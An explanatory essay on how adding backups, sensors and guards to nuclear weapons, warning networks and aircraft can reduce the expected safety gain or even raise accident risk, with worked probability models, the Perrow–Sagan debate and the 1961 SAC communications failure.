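# How added redundancy can raise accident risk in weapon systems

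## What redundancy is and why it was expected to make weapons safer

Redundancy means giving a system more components, checks or people than a task needs, so that the task still gets done if some of them fail. An airliner that can fly on one engine carries two or four. A nuclear warhead has more than one device to keep it from detonating by accident, and an early-warning network uses several kinds of sensor to watch for missiles. Engineers in hazardous industries regard redundancy as a basic way to make systems safer, and armed forces have relied on it since the 1950s. From the 1980s on, some sociologists and political scientists argued that an extra backup, alarm or guard can sometimes make a system more prone to accidents. They began with nuclear power stations and soon turned to nuclear weapons.

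Norman Fuqua's textbook definition of redundancy, reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is the existence of more than one means for accomplishing a task, so that every one of them must fail before the system does. *When Failure is an Option*, by the sociologist John Downer (2009), describes the forms this takes. Some redundant parts share the load, like aircraft engines, while others sit idle until needed, like an emergency generator. Redundancy can be as small as a spare capacitor on a circuit board or as large as a duplicate of a whole system. In the American missile programmes of the 1950s, the Air Force treated the entire missile as the redundant part and relied on having more of them than it needed. People can also provide redundancy, and one NASA engineer described the astronaut as a "redundant component" who could take over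 functions from the automatic controls.

Nearly every calculation about redundancy also depends on independence. Two components are independent when the failure of one does not change the probability that the other will fail. In *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety*, a briefing from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, Jeff Brewer (2009) formally states that the probability of two independent events both happening is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other. Coin tosses follow this rule, but Brewer points out that coin tosses, dice and casino games also have fixed and well-understood rules, whereas the fires and crashes that might set off a warhead do not.

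### Two ways for a weapon to go wrong

A weapon or warning system has two main ways to fail, whereas a bridge has one, and reducing the risk of either failure tends to increase the risk of the other. A *missed action* is a failure to act when the system should, such as an interceptor that doesn't launch or a radar that shows nothing while bombers approach. A *wrongful action* occurs when the system acts but should not.

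The accidents covered here are the accidental detonation or launch of a weapon, a false warning of attack, an attack on friendly forces, and the loss of control over a weapon by the people responsible for it. In most of these, a system acts when it should not. Failing to act when needed can also be disastrous, but that is usually a failure of defence, and the remedies for it often make wrongful action more likely.

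Suppose two sensors with independent errors watch for hostile aircraft. Each misses 10% of real threats and raises a false alarm on 1% of the occasions when there is no threat. The second sensor's effect on safety depends on the rule for combining their signals.

Under an "either" rule, the system acts if either sensor signals. It then misses a threat only when both sensors miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But a false alarm from either sensor now sets it off, and the chance of that is 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001, or 1.99%. The subtraction is needed because the sum counts cases where both sensors give a false alarm twice. Under a "both" rule, the system acts only if both sensors signal. False alarms fall to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, and misses rise to 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01, or 19%.

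A third sensor of the same quality allows a majority rule, under which any two signals out of three are enough. The system misses a threat if exactly two sensors miss it (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three do (0.1%), for a total of 2.8%. The same calculation for false alarms gives about 0.03%.

| Rule | Real threats missed | False alarm rate when nothing is there | False alarms in 10,000 quiet checks |
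|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 10% | 1% | 100 |
| Either of two | 1% | 1.99% | 199 |
| Both of two | 19% | 0.01% | 1 |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | about 0.03% | about 3 |

The "either" rule cuts missed threats tenfold but nearly doubles false alarms, even though neither sensor is defective, no hidden fault links them and nobody has been careless. Redundancy against one kind of failure has increased the other. Adding more sensors makes this trade-off steeper. With ten sensors, the "either" rule produces a false alarm rate of 9.6%, while a rule that all ten must agree before the system acts causes it to miss 65% of real threats.

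Majority voting is better than a single sensor at both catching threats and avoiding false alarms, but it requires a third sensor. It still misses more threats than the "either" rule and raises more false alarms than the "both" rule. The false alarm rate, in the last column, matters more for a warning system than for most machines. Real attacks are so rare that nearly all of the system's alarms will be false, so doubling the false alarm rate nearly doubles the total number of alarms.

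### From vacuum tubes to government offices

The theory of redundancy began with majority voting. In the early 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann wanted dependable results from computers that contained thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. The usual approach was to improve each tube. Von Neumann instead proposed feeding the same data to three identical machines and accepting whatever answer at least two of them gave. He presented the idea in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), a set of lectures at the California Institute of Technology that was published in 1956. If each machine errs with probability η, the majority errs with probability 3η² − 2η³, which gives the 2.8% in the table when η = 10%.

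Downer calls the result radical because it meant that a system could be more reliable than any of its parts. Von Neumann specified that the errors in the three lines had to be independent and that the lines had to carry the same signal whenever everything was working. If those conditions failed, he could guarantee only that the error would not exceed the sum of the separate errors, in which case the uncertainty grows with each stage of a calculation. The original argument therefore already assumed independence.

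He also allowed for mistakes by the vote counter. If it errs with probability ε, the error probability of the whole system becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). With the three sensors above, a vote counter that is wrong 1% of the time raises the miss rate from 2.8% to 3.7%, which is still much better than a single sensor's. But it raises the false alarm rate from 0.03% to 1.03%, which is slightly worse than the 1% of a single sensor with no voting.

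Von Neumann was interested in long chains of such votes. He showed that if the voting part errs at least one time in six, repeated voting drives the result towards a coin toss. Below that threshold, the error settles a little above that of the voting part itself, so parts that fail about 8% of the time give an ultimate error of about 10%. His rigorous construction needed parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time. It also roughly tripled the number of parts for every step in the longest chain, so he called it impractical. He then proposed carrying each signal on a large bundle of lines. With enough lines, the chance of failure can be made as small as one likes, but only if the faulty lines stay randomly scattered through the bundle, and he had to add a shuffling stage to keep them that way.

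In 1969, the political scientist Martin Landau extended the idea from machines to organisations in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. The paper opens with an emergency landing that Landau's plane made because of a problem with its rudder. The pilot explained afterwards that he had compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that an airliner is dependable because it is a very redundant system, and he thought governments could learn from it.

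This contradicted the prevailing doctrine that two offices doing the same job were one too many. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), Landau drew on von Neumann to argue that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability". The political scientist Jonathan Bendor later illustrated the point with car brakes, in a passage that Farnam Street also reprints. If one brake circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits both fail one time in a hundred, and three all fail one time in a thousand, so each added circuit divides the risk of total failure by ten. By contrast, Acquisition Talk calculates that a process with a hundred steps and no spares, each step 99% dependable, succeeds only 36.6% of the time.

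Acquisition Talk applies the argument to the Pentagon and recommends rival weapon projects instead of a single "best" one, partly because a lone project team may never discover that it has made a mistake. A commenter on the article adds the largest military example of redundancy, the American nuclear triad of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, and credits the Pentagon's own systems analysts with seeing that the Soviet threat called for it. In the table's terms, the triad is an "either" arrangement. It guards against a missed action, in this case a failure to retaliate, but is not meant to prevent a wrongful one.

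Landau's argument still has supporters. Michael Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011) describes a "qualified defense" of overlapping government programmes among American legal scholars. They apply the reasoning behind multiple aircraft engines to poverty relief, where food stamps and tax credits serve the same end and one may work if the other does not. Doran notes that in engineering, the exponential gain they hope for depends on components having independent risks of failure. Two agencies that answer to the same legislature and recruit from the same schools are much less obviously independent than two brake circuits.

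### Why regulators came to multiply small probabilities

Redundancy made machines more reliable, and it also let regulators calculate reliability that was too high to measure by testing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American civil aircraft, requires safety-critical parts to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, or about 114,000 years. No laboratory can run a part, or even a large batch of parts, long enough to confirm such a rate.

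Downer explains how multiplication can support reliability figures that tests alone could not demonstrate. Suppose a component fails with probability 0.0001 over some period, which laboratory tests can show. If a system has two of these components and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.0001 squared, or 0.00000001. This probability is ten thousand times lower than the tested one, and calculating it requires no further tests.

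Nuclear weapon designers face a more severe version of the same difficulty. According to Brewer, American requirements typically limit the chance of an inadvertent nuclear detonation to no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and to less than one in a million for each exposure to abnormal conditions, such as an accident. Designers cannot verify the second figure by exposing a million warheads to fire. But if two safety subsystems respond independently and each fails in only one in a thousand abnormal exposures, the weapon as a whole meets the one-in-a-million goal. Here redundancy works as a "both" rule against wrongful action, since an accidental detonation requires both subsystems to fail.

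Brewer acknowledges that the method "requires great confidence in the degree of independence achieved", and that each subsystem has to do its job even when the other is damaged or bypassed. An engineer could test the two subsystems together and count joint failures, but at one in a million these are too rare to observe. So designers look for other reasons to believe the subsystems are independent. Brewer's list includes different materials, different energy types, physical separation, separate design teams and independent reviewers who search for hidden dependencies. Downer reports that experiments with such diversity find a gain over identical backups, but a smaller one than full independence would bring.

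Airliners have proved about as safe as their regulators predicted, but Downer gives the calculations little of the credit. He credits the FAA's insistence that new aircraft closely resemble old ones, which have decades of recorded flights and crashes behind them. Few other complex technologies have such a record, and without one, regulators have to rely on the multiplication itself. Downer adds that a demand for numerical proof almost forces designers to add redundancy, "even where it might be more rather than less risky to do so".

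### Perrow, Sagan and their opponents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his doubts about redundancy from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve failed and the reactor core was damaged. The plant's builder blamed the operators, but Perrow argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the system was at fault, because several small faults had combined in a way that baffled both the operators and the builder's own experts on the site. He wrote that backup systems and good training help, but "the complexity of systems outruns all controls". Although the plant lacked a backup emergency cooling system that newer plants had to have, Perrow thought that it would probably have made no difference.

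Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984; second edition 1999) turned this into a general theory. *Normal accident theory* holds that some systems will eventually have serious accidents because they are interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, events follow so quickly and with so little slack that people cannot stop and think. Perrow calls these accidents normal because they are built into the system, even if they are rare, and compares them to dying, which is normal although each of us does it only once.

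In this theory, redundancy can both prevent accidents and contribute to them. Downer quotes Perrow as saying that two engines are better than one and four better than two. But every backup adds parts, including its own sensors, switches and connections, that can interact with the rest of the system. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who observed that extra components had been the industry's main line of defence and also the main source of failures that defeat several safeguards at once. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise a substitute for whatever has broken. In a tightly coupled one, designers must build in the substitute beforehand, which they can do only for failures they foresee, and complex systems produce failures they don't foresee. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, also criticised regulators for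 adding safety devices wherever they could and overlooking the chance that one device would interfere with another.

A group of researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere disagreed. *High-reliability theory* grew out of studies of organisations, aircraft carriers among them, that do dangerous work with very few accidents. The researchers credit good management, including redundancy, for this record. The political scientist Scott Sagan's summary of the theory, reproduced in *High reliability organizations* (2019), includes among the ingredients of safety leaders who put safety first, authority for the people closest to the danger, constant training, and multiple independent channels for communication and decisions. The theory holds that a well-designed organisation can make up for people's failings, an argument similar to Landau's. Critics outside Perrow's camp include Dulac, Marais and Leveson,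 who approach safety as systems engineers. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), they find the theory's conclusions of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No accidental nuclear war had occurred, which seemed to favour the optimists, but Sagan found a history of close calls in archives that had been secret until recently. Safeguards caused the trouble in some of them. Downer cites false indications from safety devices and backup systems in the missile-warning network. How much such episodes prove is still in dispute, because a close call can count as evidence of danger or as evidence that the defences worked.

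Sagan made the case against redundancy explicit a decade later. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States Congress to put more guards around nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards might mean less security, for three reasons. An added component can introduce a fault that disables all the others. People make less effort when they expect somebody else to do the job, which Sagan calls social shirking. They also overcompensate, taking greater risks when a backup seems to make those risks safe. The journal that published the article, *Risk Analysis*, later published two responses. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, objected that an earlier article in the journal had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards one by one to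 a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

### Reduced benefit and net harm

This debate involves two claims. The weaker claim, *reduced benefit*, is that redundancy improves safety by less than the calculation for independent parts predicts. The stronger claim, *net harm*, is that adding redundancy makes the system less safe. Downer's main argument, that real failures are more frequent than that calculation predicts, establishes the weaker claim. The abstract of *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* makes the stronger one when it refers to efforts "increasing the risks they are designed to reduce".

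A backup can prevent some accidents and cause others. Let *p* be the chance of an accident without the backup, *q* the chance that the backup fails to stop an accident that would otherwise have happened, and *r* the chance that the backup causes an accident that would not otherwise have happened. With the backup, the chance of an accident is *pq* + *r*.

Suppose a warhead has one safety subsystem that fails in one abnormal exposure out of a thousand, and designers add a second of the same quality. If the two are independent and the second creates no new dangers, then *q*, the chance that the second fails when the first has failed, is also one in a thousand, and the risk falls to one in a million. But if a fire hot enough to defeat the first subsystem has one chance in ten of defeating the second, the risk is one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times higher than calculated, though still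 ten times lower than with a single subsystem. The reduced benefit is serious because the weapon no longer meets its requirement. Even if every such fire defeated both subsystems, the second would be wasted effort but would not make the weapon less safe.

Shared weakness alone, then, cannot produce net harm. Net harm requires a large enough *r* or a rise in *p*, which would happen if crews handled the weapon more roughly because they trusted the second subsystem. If *p* is unchanged, the backup does net harm when *r* exceeds *p*(1 − *q*), that is, when it causes more accidents than it prevents. The same formula applies to the two-sensor example. Under the "either" rule, the second sensor stops none of the first one's false alarms, so *q* is 1, and it adds 0.99% of its own. This is net harm when measured in wrongful actions, though a commander who mainly fears a missed attack may gladly accept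 it.

The claims also require different evidence. Reduced benefit can be shown by comparing a system's record with the calculation that justified it. Showing net harm requires a comparison with the same system without the backup, which has rarely been in service under the same conditions. The formula also helps explain why the dispute is most intense over nuclear weapons. When accidents are common, a backup can cause a few and still prevent more than it causes. But if *p* is already one in a million, another safeguard can prevent at most one accident in a million exposures. A side effect that causes accidents at about that rate would cancel the gain, and it would be far too rare for any test to reveal.

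## One cause that disables every backup

A common-cause failure occurs when one event or process makes several components fail together. It does the most damage when the components are backups for one another, because they can all fail at once. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, the NASA engineer Jones (2025) traces such failures to problems in specification, design, manufacturing, operation and maintenance, and advises designers not to let redundant units share controls, a power supply or a location. Two radios powered by the same generator both fail when it stops, and one fire can burn through every cable in a tunnel.

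A repeated maintenance error can disable units that have no physical connection. In *The Danger of Common Cause Failure*, O'Connor gives the example of Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, which was carrying 172 people from Miami to the Bahamas when all three engines failed. Mechanics had left out the O-ring seals that keep oil in the engines. Having three engines is ample protection against a worn bearing in one of them, but not against the same mistake in all three.

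A maintenance error also caused a failure at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming in October 2010. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a 2015 fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that one badly installed circuit card made a launch control centre lose contact with 50 nuclear-armed missiles for nearly an hour. A spokesperson said that the base could still monitor the missiles' security, but Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, worried that the launch centres had lost the ability to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch. The launch centres used the same links to fire the missiles and to cancel a launch, so the fault weakened protection against both a failure to launch when ordered and an unauthorised launch.

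Identical units also share any mistake in their design. This is true of spares on the shelf as well as installed units, and Jones (2012) finds that common-mode failures make both less dependable. Copies of a computer program or an AI model can share errors in the same way.

Physically separating backups protects against a fire or a flood, but not against environmental causes that cover a continent. On 23 May 1967, a solar storm disrupted American military radio and radar. According to National Geographic's *How Sun-Watchers Stopped World War III in 1967*, officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, had less than 30 minutes to decide whether the interference was natural or a Soviet attempt to mask an attack. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) had radars at three sites thousands of kilometres apart, but all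 three were at high latitudes and exposed to the same storm. Scientists monitoring solar activity identified the cause in time. As EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* points out, "space weather" was still a new concept, so a similar storm a few years earlier might have been harder to explain.

### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers introduced in 1975, is the simplest way to include shared causes in the calculation. In this model, a fraction β of each unit's failures come from causes that strike every unit at once, and the remaining 1 − β occur independently.

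If a single unit fails with probability *p*, a shared cause disables the whole set with probability β*p*. Without a shared cause, the set fails only if all *n* units happen to fail separately, which has probability ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ. The chance of losing every unit is therefore approximately

P ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ.

The formula is approximate because it counts twice the rare occasions when both things happen. With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, it gives these results:

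| Units | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 | Share of total failures due to a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% | 93% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.100% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.100% | more than 99.99% |

The second unit makes total failure about nine times less likely, compared with a hundred times if the units were independent. The third removes only 7% of the remaining risk, and a fourth removes almost nothing. No number of units can bring the risk below β*p*, which here is 0.1%. The last column shows why Jones's title uses the word "dominate". Several sound units rarely fail together by coincidence, so when a highly redundant system fails completely, the cause is usually something its parts had in common.

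Once a system has two units, a designer gains more by reducing β than by adding copies. If better separation halves β to 0.05, the risk for a pair falls to 0.059%, well below the risk for three or four units at the old β. Jones recommends much the same remedies as Brewer for warheads, along with shielding and different manufacturers, but warns that external events may still defeat these measures.

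The model also applies to wrongful actions. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's false alarms in the earlier example come from a cause that triggers both sensors at once. Under the "both" rule, the false alarm rate rises from 0.01% to 0.108%, which is still far lower than a single sensor's. Under the "either" rule, the shared cause slightly reduces the rate, from 1.99% to 1.89%, because two sensors triggered together produce one false alarm instead of two.

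### How large is β?

Jones states that common causes typically account for 10% of all failures. The blog post *Typical Common Cause?* reports that NASA's guide to probabilistic risk assessment suggests the same figure when no other data are available, and that a separate study for the Space Shuttle found 13%. These figures are for spacecraft and industrial equipment and may not hold for a warning network or a warhead.

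One number also may not fit groups of every size. In *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy?*, Harden (2017) calculated the reliability of up to eight parallel communication lines on a spacecraft, any one of which would be enough. The space industry had too few records of shared failures, so Harden used data from nuclear power stations. In these data, the share of failures that disabled every unit was 6.9% in groups of two, 4.1% in groups of three and 0.4% in groups of eight.

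If one line fails once in a thousand missions, Harden's illustrative figure, two fail together about once in 14,300 missions and eight about once in 233,000. A beta-factor model with β fixed at 6.9% would put the failure rate for all eight lines about sixteen times higher. The model's floor on the failure rate is too rigid, because some causes disable two or three units but not all eight. A fourth or fifth unit can therefore still help, but the gain is small for the trouble. On Harden's figures, eight lines still fail together four times as often as two truly independent lines would. Failures of eight units at once are also so rare that estimates of their frequency can depend heavily on analysts' starting assumptions.

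O'Connor cites much higher figures, with common causes contributing between 20% and 80% of the time that reactor safety systems are unavailable. This does not contradict the one-tenth figure, because β is a share of the failures of single units, whereas O'Connor's percentages are shares of the unavailability of whole systems. Independent failures rarely coincide to disable a whole system, so even a small β can account for most system failures. For a pair of units that each fail 1% of the time, the beta-factor model produces shares of 20% to 80% when β is only about 0.25% to 3.7%.

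Engineers who lack records often score a design against a checklist and convert the score into a value for β, as in the international safety standard IEC 61508. *Typical Common Cause?* warns of circular reasoning when the estimate includes a company's opinion of its own practices. A company with poor maintenance is likely to overrate its maintenance, obtain a low β and conclude that a less robust design is good enough.

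In *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) examined these problems in NASA's decision whether to send two identical rovers to Mars in 2003, which they had assessed for the agency in 2001. Some programme managers, they write, believe that a redundant component halves the probability of failure. That is true only if the failures are independent, and even then halving is exact only for a component that fails half the time. The two components may face the same external loads. Using the same design for both is also cheapest, since nobody has to pay for a second one, but a single design error can then defeat both.

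Their conclusion is more favourable to redundancy than the title suggests. A second component generally does reduce the probability of failure, and twin spacecraft had worked well for the Viking and Voyager missions. The question for a manager is whether the reduction is worth the price once the analysis includes the dependencies between components. The paper argues that these dependencies reduce the benefit of redundancy. Sagan's article on guards at nuclear facilities, published in the same journal that year, made the stronger claim of net harm.

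### The night the lines to Colorado went dead

The clearest military case of a shared cause is a communications failure on 24 November 1961, sometimes called the Black Forest event after the location of a relay station in Colorado. SAC's headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska, relied on long-distance lines for reports from the air defence headquarters at Colorado Springs and from the BMEWS radars, which watched for missiles over the Arctic.

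The Air Force had taken care to provide more than one route. Ray's official history, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, describes two from the radar at Thule, Greenland, to Colorado Springs. One ran through 1,950 miles of submarine cable to Newfoundland and then by commercial microwave relay through New York, Georgia and Texas. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and on to Labrador, then continued on commercial circuits. This route had become fully operational on 15 September 1961, ten weeks before the failure. The two routes left Greenland by different means, but both reached Colorado Springs on commercial circuits.

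*4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), published in the *Washington Star* four months later, gave the first detailed account. At about five in the morning, lights on a board in SAC's underground command post showed that something had gone wrong with BMEWS. The officers knew that a Soviet attack might well begin by destroying the radars. They told their commander, General Thomas Power, and tried to check with Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too.

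Either an attack had begun or the equipment was faulty, and both seemed unlikely. Intelligence had reported no Soviet preparations for a strike, although the crisis over Berlin was at its height. The circuits were duplicated and in places triplicated, which was supposed to make it impossible for all of them to fail together. Power ordered SAC's alert bombers, already loaded with hydrogen bombs, to taxi to their runways and be ready to take off. His staff prepared for war while looking for a defect in the communications.

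The lines came back after just over four minutes, and SAC learned that the radars and Colorado Springs were unharmed. Power's staff let the bombers keep moving as a precaution, and half of SAC's bomber force was ready for take-off twelve and a half minutes after the first order. Power then returned the force to its routine alert.

Later accounts differ on the number of radar stations and on which part broke. Fryklund mentions two stations, but the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation counts three. Fryklund is probably right about the number in service, since the third station, in England, did not begin operating until 1963. The Union of Concerned Scientists, drawing on the journalist Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, attributes the failure to a single switch belonging to AT&T. The Week's *7 close calls in the nuclear age* attributes it to an overheated motor at the relay station. The two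 explanations may be compatible, but the Pentagon refused to publish the exact cause in 1962, so the question remains open.

The accounts agree on the underlying weakness. Fryklund reports that the backup lines "all ran together at one point" and attributes this to a design mistake that engineers had since corrected. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that AT&T had falsely assured the government that it was providing redundant circuits. SAC had therefore relied on AT&T's assurance, apparently without tracing the full routes.

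The accounts disagree most over how the alarm ended. In Fryklund's version, it ended when the lines came back. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that a bomber circling over Thule made contact with the radar station, after which SAC called off the alert, and the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation also describes radio contact from a B-52. Both could have happened within a few minutes of each other. But *Threatening Coincidence*, a timeline from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, says that only the bomber's contact averted a response.

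This last claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence from 1962. Power had ordered the bombers only as far as the runways. Fryklund explains that even after take-off they would have turned back unless they received a further order, and that the country's leaders would have had at least two hours to check the alarm. Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War* cites a *New York Times* report in which Power said he had not alerted the President because he suspected a signal failure. Officials had an interest in sounding reassuring, and Fryklund makes clear they had kept the story secret partly to avoid alarming the public. Even so, none of these accounts indicates that SAC was one radio call away from launching an attack.

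### When silence looks like an attack

A single line through the Colorado relay would have gone dead just as the several lines did, so the extra lines protected SAC less than it believed. This shared failure reduced the benefit of redundancy, but the danger came from how the officers interpreted it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, they feared an attack because a simultaneous breakdown of both connections seemed so improbable.

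Invented figures show how much this inference depends on the lines failing independently. Suppose the chance of a Soviet attack at a given moment is one in a million, an attack would certainly silence every line, and each line has a one in a thousand chance of being out of order.

| The lines | Chance that a fault silences them all | What silence most likely means |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 1 in 1,000 | A fault, by 1,000 to 1 |
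| Three independent lines | 1 in a billion | An attack, by 1,000 to 1 |
| Three lines with β = 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | A fault, by 100 to 1 |

Officers who wrongly believe that their three lines of the last kind are independent will be off by a factor of 100,000 and will treat a probable fault as near-certain proof of war. If they had only one line, they would know that it often failed and would be slower to suspect missiles.

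Even this mistake does not guarantee net harm, because three lines with a shared weakness still go silent less often than one, ten times less often in the example. The backups increase the number of dangerous reactions only if officers are more than ten times as likely to react dangerously to each silence. That is quite possible if officers used to respond to silence by calling the repair crew and now respond by sending bombers to the runway. The severity of the reaction also matters, because commanders can recall bombers but not a launched missile.

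The 1961 event does not settle whether SAC had reached that point, because nobody knows what Power would have done if SAC had relied on a single line that everyone expected to fail occasionally. He put the bombers on alert but suspected a fault and did not involve the President, which suggests that he only half believed his circuits were independent. A commander who fully trusted the calculation would have had much less reason to hesitate.

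Preventing such a misreading requires a source of information that does not pass through the same weak point. A bomber over Thule could provide one by radioing the station directly to check that it still existed. SAC later had another, a bomb alarm system developed by Western Union, which entered service on 1 September 1962, according to a NORAD history for the second half of that year. The system had sensors at 98 places in the continental United States and at the Thule and Clear radar sites, and reported the time and location of nuclear explosions. Had it existed in 1961, it could have helped distinguish a destroyed radar from a dead telephone line, provided that its own signals did not run through the same relay.

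Redundancy can also do net harm before anything fails if people use the calculated risk to decide how much danger to accept. In the earlier warhead example, a second safety subsystem cuts the calculated risk in each accident from one in a thousand to one in a million, but the true risk is one in ten thousand. If commanders then approve flights or movements that expose the warhead to twenty times as many accidents, the total risk is twice what it was with one subsystem. They could accept up to a thousand times as many accidents before losing the benefit of the second subsystem if the calculated figure were right, but the real limit is ten times as many.

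## Backups that start accidents

A backup can wreck the system directly, even if nobody misunderstands it or relies on it too heavily. A spare engine can explode, and a safety device can come loose and jam the machine it protects. These accidents make up *r* in the formula *pq* + *r*, and they are the most direct way for a backup to do net harm. After each one, it is reasonable to ask whether the system would have been safer without the backup, though the answer is often less obvious than it seems.

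### How many engines should an airliner have?

Sagan uses the number of engines on a large aircraft as an example. Each extra engine makes it more likely that at least one will keep running, but that engine can also blow up or start a fire that destroys the others. In a passage that Farnam Street reprints, Sagan assumes, for illustration, that 40% of engine failures are destructive.

Let *p* be the chance that an engine fails during a flight and *c* the share of failures that destroy the aircraft. Each engine destroys the aircraft with probability *cp*, fails harmlessly with probability (1 − *c*)*p*, and otherwise keeps running. Suppose the aircraft can fly on any one of its *n* engines and that each engine's behaviour is independent of the others', except when one destroys the aircraft.

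The aircraft can be lost in two ways. At least one engine may fail destructively. The chance that none does is (1 − *cp*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *cp*)ⁿ. Alternatively, every engine may fail harmlessly and leave the aircraft without power, which has probability ((1 − *c*)*p*)ⁿ. These two events cannot happen on the same flight, so their probabilities add up:

P(loss) = 1 − (1 − *cp*)ⁿ + ((1 − *c*)*p*)ⁿ.

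The table uses *p* = 0.1, which is absurdly high for a real engine but keeps the arithmetic readable.

| Engines | Loss if no failure is destructive | Loss if 10% are destructive | Loss if 40% are destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.9% | 15.1% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a second engine reduces the risk slightly, but adding a third makes the aircraft more dangerous than with just one. With two engines, the chance that both fail harmlessly is only 0.36%, so a third can reduce that risk very little. But it raises the chance of a destructive failure from 7.8% to 11.5%.

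The middle column shows the version of the example that Downer uses to qualify Perrow's remark about engines. It compares two engines with four. Even if only one failure in ten is destructive, four engines are more dangerous than two, but still much safer than one.

The formula also shows when each extra engine reduces the risk. Going from one engine to two changes the risk by −*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*c*), so the second engine helps whenever *c* is below one half, meaning that most failures are harmless, however reliable the engines are. The condition for a third engine is much stricter when *p* is small. The third engine adds a destructive risk of about *cp* and removes a risk of about *p*², so it helps only if *c* is smaller than about *p*, which is harder to satisfy the more reliable the engines are. For example, if an engine fails once in 10,000 flights, a third one makes the aircraft safer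 only if fewer than about one failure in 10,000 is destructive.

According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis for its 777 and concluded that two reliable modern engines carried a lower risk of serious accidents than three or more. Designers can also reduce *c*. Downer notes that the FAA requires engine casings to be able to contain fragments of a broken fan blade. In Sagan's example, halving *c* to 20% cuts the risk for a twin-engined aircraft from 8.2% to 4.6%, whereas adding a third engine would raise it.

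Yellman also uses airliner engines as an example. He divides related failures into cascading failures, in which one component's failure causes another's, and failures from a common external cause. A common cause only defeats the backups. Downer recounts how volcanic ash did this in 1982, when it stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. An engine that explodes, however, does harm that the designers would have avoided by leaving that engine off the aircraft.

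In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the shrapnel cut all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. Each system had its own pumps and fluid, and the industry had regarded the loss of all three as impossible. The aircraft would have been safer that day without its third engine. But the two engines on the wings kept running, and the crew steered by varying their power, which saved some of the passengers.

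### Who or what decides that a part has failed?

Many backups also need something to decide when to use them, as von Neumann's three machines needed a vote counter. Downer explains that when an airliner's engine fails, an electronic supervisor senses the failure, cuts off the fuel, adjusts the rudder and compensates for the missing thrust. The supervisor and its sensors can fail too. Duplicating the supervisor would not solve this, because something would then have to choose between the two, and so on indefinitely. At some level there has to be a single point of failure, a part whose failure is enough to bring down the whole system. Such mechanisms "just have to work correctly", according to a 1993 report to the FAA that Downer quotes.

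Imperfect switching to a backup can greatly reduce reliability. *Design for Validation* (Johnson and Butler, 1991) models a computer with two processors, the second of which takes over when the first fails. At the failure rate it uses, each processor would fail about once in a thousand ten-hour missions. With perfect switching, the pair would fail about once in a million missions. But theorists have proved that no two-processor system can detect every fault and switch correctly every time. If the system mishandles one fault in a thousand, the risk rises to about three in a million. The chance that either processor develops a fault during a mission is about two in a thousand, and mishandling one in a thousand of these faults adds about two failures per million missions.

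Imperfect switching has thus tripled the risk, but the pair is still over 300 times more dependable than a single processor. In this model a mishandled fault has the same effect as an exploding engine, so the second processor does net harm only if the switching mishandles more than about half of all faults. A more serious threat, which the model does not include, is a switch that acts when nothing is wrong. If the switching logic shut down a healthy computer once in 500 missions, the pair would be less dependable than one processor with no switch.

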